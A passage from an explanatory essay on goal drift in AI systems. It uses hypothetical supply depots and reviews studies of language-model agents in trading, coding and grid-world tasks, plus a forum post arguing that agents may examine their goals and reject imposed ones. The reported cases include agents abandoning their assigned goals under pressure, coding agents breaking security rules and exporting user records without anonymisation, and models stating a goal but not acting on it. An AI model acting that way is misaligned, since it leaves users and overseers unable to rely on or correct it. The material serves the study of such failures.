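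A reader's comment on Goertzel's post points out that the measure of distance detects movement away from the system's settled state but doesn't distinguish damage from justified revision. A system with a deeply possessed goal could therefore undo a correction as if it were damage.

In depot D, the goal's statement is missing, so Goertzel's first repair rule would apply, and the system would try to derive the statement from its memories. If it still has the first year's records, which link full shelves to punctual deliveries, it might restore the original goal. If the clean-up left only recent records, in which the routine only fills shelves, it would probably write "keep stock high" instead, and the successful repair would have turned D into something like C.

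Goertzel suggests checking whether different repair routes lead to the same goal. If they don't, he concludes that the system never had one definite value. For depot D, the more natural explanation is that it once had a definite goal and now has conflicting traces of it. The check would still be useful, because it would alert an engineer to the conflict before the system settled on one of the traces.

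Depot B fits his other repair rule, since the statement exists but no longer affects decisions. Reconnecting it would put Depot B in the same position as Depot A, which would help only if the system also corrected its forecast. A repair process could also remove the mismatch by rewriting the statement to match the routine, so someone has to build in the assumption that the routine is the one that's wrong.

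Depots B and D currently have no repair process, so neither possesses the goal of punctual delivery. They don't possess the goal of high stock either, because if someone set the routine's reserve level to zero, the routine would follow the new level. A system that still learned, and that rewarded itself for full shelves, might raise the level again, which would restore the drifted goal rather than the original one.

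Even when repair aims at the original goal, it can undo a deliberate change to that goal. Suppose the health authority decides, for good reasons, to turn the depot into an emergency store, and edits the record but leaves the old memories in place. If repair undoes a fifth of the remaining revision each month, about half of the revision will be gone after three months (0.8³ ≈ 0.51 remains) and 89 per cent after ten. To make the revision last, the authority would have to change the memories as well, or signal to the repair process that the goal has changed.

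Goertzel wants to prevent accidental and unsupervised changes to goals, not to keep goals fixed forever. His own goals have changed, since he once planned never to have children and now has five. But his gate, as he describes it, tests whether the system can recover from a change, not whether the change is right. Another reader comments that repairing one value may damage others. For example, a depot that restored punctuality by sending out half-empty vans might spend the money it needed for medicines.

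*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) therefore recommends separating repair from revision. An inner loop holds the agent to its goal, and an outer loop revises the goal if the agent persistently fails to meet it. Combining the two, according to the paper, leads either to rigidity or to uncontrolled drift. But persistent failure doesn't show whether the goal or the code is at fault. In depot B, an outer loop might respond to a long run of late deliveries by dropping the goal of punctuality, even though the stocking routine was the problem.

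In the five-layer design, the agent needs its owner's approval to change its founding mission, so the owner needs a way to tell drift from a justified revision. In depot B, an engineer could compare the old sentence with what the vans do and ask whether anyone had meant to change the goal. In depot D there is no sentence to compare, so she would have to find the designers and ask what the depot was for.

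## Evidence from language-model agents

Researchers can run experiments similar to the four depot cases with language-model agents. These agents use a language model to work through a task in many steps, calling software tools and reading the results. Developers usually state the agent's goal in the system prompt. An experimenter can leave that text alone, rewrite it or surround it with conflicting material, and then observe what the agent does.

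### The prompt as a goal record

In this comparison, the system prompt is the goal record, and the instrumental code is the model's weights and context. The weights are the numbers that training has adjusted, and they hold the model's skills and preferences. The context is all the text the agent has read and written so far.

Language-model agents are only loosely comparable to an AI whose instrumental code has drifted. None of these agents rewrites its own weights, so only the context can drift during a test, and the results can't show how a system that edits its own program would behave. Developers also trained the weights beforehand on many other tasks, not as a means to the goal in the prompt, so the agent is less like the stocking routine than like a new manager with habits from earlier jobs. Finally, the prompt is part of the same text as the agent's past messages, rather than a separate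 file, so a later message can compete with it.

Experiments in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* suggest that a model can keep using its prompt as the source of its goal while it writes code. The researchers gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct prompts that listed two to four small programming tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. Such a model can't carry an internal state through a long stretch of code, because each transfer to a later word uses up one of its limited number of layers. The researchers propose that it keeps rereading the task in the prompt, compares it with the code written so far, and does whatever remains. Partway through one task, they changed what the model's goal heads (the attention heads that read the goal) took from the prompt, and the model began to write code for a different task.

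Blocking 122 goal heads from attending to the task made little difference, but blocking 250 heads sharply reduced the model's success. Someone who had tested only the smaller group might have mistakenly concluded that the model didn't need the prompt.

If this explanation is right, the goal record doesn't determine the agent's next step by itself, even while the agent is using it. The next step depends on both the prompt and the progress visible in the context, so a misleading history could change the agent's behavior without changing its goal record. However, these programming tasks were short, and drift is more of a concern in long ones.

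### Profit first, emissions later

*Technical Report*, by Rauno Arike and colleagues, describes a longer task in which an agent manages the portfolio of a fictional hedge fund. In each step, which covers one quarter, the agent can trade stocks and look up companies' emissions. The fast-growing stocks are all in polluting companies. In one quarter, for example, analysts forecast growth of 11 per cent for a polluter and 1.67 per cent for a clean company, so an agent can't raise profits and cut emissions with the same purchase.

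The simpler test lasted 30 quarters. The prompt gave the agent one of two goals, while news articles and emails favoured the other. In one example, a pension fund complained that green investing was hurting its members. No message told the agent to change its goal. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of each experiment.

The drift score for wrong actions compares each run with a run without pressure. An agent that put 80 per cent of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60 per cent with it had a drift score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. When the goal was profit and the prompt simply stated it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, and the two smaller models scored between 0.5 and 0.6. When the goal was emissions, the four models scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding to the prompt that the assigned goal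 was the agent's "one and only goal", along with an instruction to ignore the other, significantly reduced drift in every model.

A harder test included a temporary goal. The agent's main goal was low emissions, but it was to maximise returns until the fund held $5 billion, which would open up large environmental investments. The agent had to notice for itself when the fund reached the target, then sell its polluting stocks and return to cutting emissions. The researchers designed this as an early test for intrinsification, since an agent might go on seeking profit after profit had served its purpose. They varied the length of the profit phase and watched the agent for ten quarters afterwards.

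This test needed a second score, for failing to act, because an agent could buy clean stocks and still keep the polluters it already owned. If polluters made up 30 per cent of its final portfolio, compared with 5 per cent in a run without a profit phase, the agent scored 0.25.

Longer profit phases led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for wrong purchases in 240 runs, some with profit phases of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though it kept a few polluting stocks in the hardest conditions. Without added pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely clean stocks but kept more polluting ones as the profit phase lengthened. Across the models, drift through inaction (keeping polluting stocks) was consistently greater than drift through action (buying them).

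The researchers also asked the agents to state their goals at the end of the test that combined pressure with a profit phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a goal that conflicted with the prompt, while GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs. In those runs, GPT-4o mini's description of its goal had shifted along with its behaviour, although nobody had changed the recorded goal.

### Taking over from an agent that drifted

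Newer models did much better on the simpler test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran it on GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, testing the last two with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before answering. They used a firmer prompt, which told the agent to apply the goal to its existing holdings as well as to new money. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of these models drifted in 30 quarters of pressure, though GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison, did.

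The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. The prompt still gave profit as the goal, but the context now contained 30 quarters in which an agent had increasingly bought clean stocks. Qwen3-235B and standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually seemed to identify the right goal but struggled to pursue it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to profit. All the models started from the same drifted run, so a different run might have affected them differently.

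Another version of the experiment used the temporary goal, this time with emissions first and profit second. GPT-4o-mini managed the fund through the emissions phase and for ten more quarters, and then another model took over for ten quarters. After a 32-quarter emissions phase, most models identified profit as the current goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the clean ones. Only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated its drift within the ten quarters.

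Drift was lower after a 16-quarter phase, but part of that difference may come from how the score is calculated, since a longer history can raise it even if the model follows its goal equally well. Suppose the fund receives $10 million a quarter and stocks keep their value. After 32 quarters of buying clean stocks and ten more in which GPT-4o-mini fails to switch, the fund holds $420 million of them. If the next model invests every new dollar for profit over the next ten quarters but sells nothing, $420 million of the final $520 million still serves the wrong goal, so the drift score is 0.81. After a 16-quarter phase, the same behaviour gives a score of 0.72 (260 ÷ 360).

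The effect of a bad history also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the prompt told the agents to put insured patients first, while news alerts and warnings pushed them to treat the sickest first. When models inherited GPT-4o-mini's history of responding to this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is easier to correct than managing a portfolio, but they don't rule out other explanations, such as the models' preferences about who should get treatment.

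### Stating the right goal and not following it

In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the record of the goal itself. After a model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they edited its system prompt to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini and both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably adopted the new goal at once. The thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did too in most cases. In one run it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite" of its mandate, judging its past purchases by the new record, much as the system in depot C would.

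Qwen3-235B and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Changing the record had no visible effect on them in ten quarters, so the record had become inert by the definition used for the depots. Yet the original prompt had presumably led them to pursue profit. A prompt can apparently be live at the start of a task and inert after 15 rounds, even though the weights never change. The models also kept pursuing the old goal after its statement was gone, which is what Goertzel's deletion test is meant to detect, although the context still contained many examples of profit-seeking.

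These two models mostly failed to recognise the new goal, so their results aren't evidence against the idea that a correctly understood record determines what a system pursues. The inherited emissions phase tests that idea better, because most models identified the right goal in it but still didn't fully follow it. In a similar run without an inherited history, Qwen3-235B wrote that profit was now its sole objective and named two clean stocks as "prime candidates for sale". It then decided it had no explicit orders to sell them and kept both.

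This suggests that a correct record isn't enough. The record guided where the models put new money, which went into profitable stocks, but not what they did with the old ones. The split resembles the one between a rat's lever-pressing and its visits to the food tray.

Some models may have had the right goal but misunderstood what it required. There is good evidence of this for GPT-5-mini. It struggled after taking over a drifted portfolio when Menon and colleagues left out the sentence about existing holdings, and it consistently followed the goal when they put the sentence back. Misunderstanding is a weaker explanation for the other models' failures, because restoring the sentence helped them little or not at all, and the prompt in the emissions-phase test already told agents to sell investments that no longer served the current goal.

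The models' statements are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a model can repeat the goal from its prompt without using it to choose an action. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) reports a similar gap in tool use. In tasks that required an external tool, the standard version of Qwen3-235B often judged correctly that it needed the tool but didn't use it. This was about 43 percentage points more common than judging the tool unnecessary and using it anyway. In the version that reasons first, the difference was about 2 points.

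*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) examined models' internals for signs that they recognised when they needed a tool. Most of the mismatches arose in turning that recognition into action, rather than in the recognition itself. These findings concern judgements about tools, not goals, but they make it more plausible that a model could represent its goal correctly and act on something else.

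*STOCKTAKE* (2026) points out that an agent may lose money because it never noticed a shift in demand, or because it noticed the shift and still placed the wrong order. Comparing the agent with an ideal manager who knows the true demand does not separate these failures, so the study compares it with a reference policy that has only the information the agent has. A similar comparison would help to distinguish depot A, which has a bad forecast, from one that knowingly keeps a harmful reserve.

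### Copying the past

Models that drift may simply be continuing the pattern in their context rather than pursuing a rival goal. Arike and colleagues tested this in *Technical Report* by replacing the agent's messages from the profit phase with random strings. The more random text the context contained, the higher the agent's drift score was afterwards. Most scores were much lower when the replacement was one repeated token, so distance from the prompt wasn't the main cause of the drift.

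The paper calls the evidence for copying only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant. The test also gives the highest possible drift score to an agent that copies nonsense, because that agent can't call its trading tools, even though it isn't pursuing profit or any other goal. The result shows that bad examples can disrupt an agent, but not that copying explains why agents with normal histories keep their shares in polluting companies.

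Copying may also partly explain why some models looked steady in the simpler test. An agent that starts well and then repeats itself will resist 30 quarters of pressure, whether or not it consults its goal each time. The temporary goal exposed this weakness because the agent then had to stop doing what it had done before in order to succeed.

Plain repetition doesn't explain all the evidence, however. In the emissions-phase test, most models stopped buying clean stocks, although they had inherited dozens of examples of buying them. Some of the models that continued the pattern applied it to new circumstances. After one takeover from GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-235B compared the emissions of that quarter's stocks and recommended the lowest. Standard Claude Sonnet 4.5, after its prompt changed, worked out a new split between the two fastest-growing stocks available. If this is copying, the models are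 copying the pursuit of a goal rather than particular purchases, which is hard to distinguish from having the goal.

To test whether an agent that keeps buying clean stocks has come to pursue low emissions or is only continuing a pattern, an experimenter could offer it a more effective way to cut emissions, such as lending a polluter money for new filters. An agent that was only continuing the pattern would probably keep buying clean stocks, while one that had come to pursue low emissions should consider the loan.

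Even if copying explains all the drift, it doesn't restore the record's authority, because the tendency to continue a pattern is in the trained weights, which are part of the code in this comparison. But copying would make it less likely that the agent has acquired a new goal, so the agent would resemble depot B more than depot C.

Trained values seem to matter too. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule in the system prompt and then 12 programming requests in random order. Some rules favoured security or privacy, and others favoured a competing value such as speed. Comments in the code contained arguments against the agent's rule. The researchers ran each version ten times with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1.

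GPT-5 mini's violations rose from none at the start to 100 per cent by the ninth request when the rule was to save time by skipping a security check and the comments favoured the check. It drifted little when the rule required the check and the comments favoured speed. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 also gave way to pressure for privacy but hardly at all to pressure against it. Grok Code Fast 1 did the reverse, and sometimes wrote openly to users that it was exporting their records without anonymising them.

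Copying alone wouldn't produce this asymmetry, because the agents started without a history of violations in either direction, but it may have sped up the drift once the violations began. Some of the comments also looked like official notices from lawyers or security staff, so an agent might reasonably have concluded that its employer's rules had changed. Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that they did only limited analysis of the causes and that their rules were somewhat contrived. Many developers would prefer an agent to break a rule that required it to put passwords into source code.

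A strong tendency to obey the system prompt doesn't protect a model from drift. Menon and colleagues gave models a profit goal in the system prompt, then sent a user message asking for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it more often than the remaining models, yet was among the most prone to inherited drift. Both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user, although they had switched goals promptly when the system prompt changed. For these models, the goal record seems to include whatever the user asked for most recently.

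All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so later ones may be steadier, or may fail in other ways.

### The pull of a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests GPT-OSS-20B in a grid world where it only has to reach a goal square. The study gives the model no drifted history and no arguments against its goal. The model reliably fetched a key to unlock a door but sometimes picked up the key when there was no door.

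The study calls the useless key an "implicit goal", meaning an object that looks like a goal but has no value for the task. The key would be evidence of a built-in goal only if the model tended to seek keys, and there is some sign that it does. On the grid without a door, 75 per cent of the model's wrong moves took it closer to the key. On another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and the model picked up the key on one of them in about 67 per cent of runs.

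The researchers suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress, perhaps from text about games, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't always override this association. If so, the model is still using a means it learned earlier, even where that means is useless. The effect is modest, since about 97 per cent of the model's moves on the grid without a door were optimal.

The researchers also trained probes, small programs that read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, identifying 70 to 75 per cent of the squares correctly. They usually placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions but recovered the walls poorly. The researchers then checked whether wrong moves made sense on the model's own map. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered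 one.

Those moves look like depot A's mistakes, which came from a false belief. But the recovered map is imperfect, and the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the map, so some of the apparent false beliefs may be probe errors.

Another probe was used to test for plans. After the model had reasoned, the probe predicted its next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Before reasoning, its accuracy for the next move was only 42 per cent, but it predicted sequences of five or more moves better than it did after reasoning. It still got all five moves right only 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent by chance. The model's activity therefore contains traces of a plan as well as of the next move.

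The researchers found weaker evidence that the model uses the information the probes detected. They altered its internal activity to indicate a different location for the model or its goal. Altering a single layer had no effect, and the model's choice of moves changed only when they altered every layer at once, at certain places in the text. The experiments on Qwen-2.5-Coder give stronger evidence that an internal representation of a task guides action, but they involved a different model and a different kind of task.

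### A model that examines its own goals

In all these tests, researchers compare the goal in the prompt with the agent's behaviour. A capable agent might make that comparison itself. The forum post *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, whose author also co-wrote the chapter on goal changes by Herd and his colleagues, argues that future agents probably will. It imagines a successor to Claude that behaves well, reasons at length and remembers its conclusions.

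Developers train a language-model agent to divide a task into subgoals and to check why it is pursuing each one. For example, an agent sorting product reviews can trace this subgoal to the goal of judging the product, and trace that goal to a user's request. No further written goal explains why it follows the request. It does so because of tendencies in its weights, which neither the agent nor its developers fully understand.

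The post then argues that an agent has a practical reason to keep asking what its goal is, because misunderstanding a goal makes it harder to achieve. The agent may conclude that its goal is to follow instructions, or to be helpful and honest, as its developers hoped. Or it may decide that it merely acts on whatever appears in its context and could just as well supply its own goals. If a script keeps inserting a goal into its reasoning, it might reject that goal as someone else's attempt to control it. It might also consider how its values would apply if it ran the world, a situation far from anything in its training. An agent with lasting memory would need to reach such a conclusion only once.

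This gives a reason why a system with a buried goal would work out what that goal is, which Omohundro merely expected. It also reverses the usual worry about drift, because the agent stops treating the prompt as its goal once it has examined the weights behind its obedience, even if those weights never change.

The post gives several reasons why this might not happen. An agent that wants to fetch coffee gains nothing by deciding to want something else. Training on long tasks penalises agents that change goals halfway, and developers can monitor an agent's written reasoning. A well-behaved agent may also choose good goals on reflection, as people with decent values usually do. According to the post, these protections probably won't last. For instance, training discourages goal changes only about enough to prevent them during training, so a stronger temptation later could overcome its effect.

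It is harder to say whether the agent would discover its goal or invent one. Its weights fit many descriptions of its goal, and an agent that settled on one might then act on it, making it true. The post allows for this by using "top-level goals" mainly to mean whatever the agent decides to regard as its top-level goals.

The author had found no experiment on this risk by September 2025. The closest was a 2024 study of whether models could move sensibly from a subgoal back to the goal above it. The author also questioned Claude Opus 4.1 in a single long conversation. The model could follow the argument and produced many of the steps itself, but only with substantial prodding, and it expressed some interest in preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals. Because this was one conversation with leading questions, it can't show what a model would do unprompted.

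In the trading tests, reasoning mostly brought models back to the written goal. The thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed the edited prompt that the standard version missed. But those models were reasoning about which stocks to buy under a goal that the prompt spelled out, and they had no reason to ask why they should follow the prompt. Reasoning also didn't always lead models to follow written instructions. Among the coding agents, GPT-5 mini broke the efficiency rule after reading it and writing down its intention to break it, according to a second model that judged its work.
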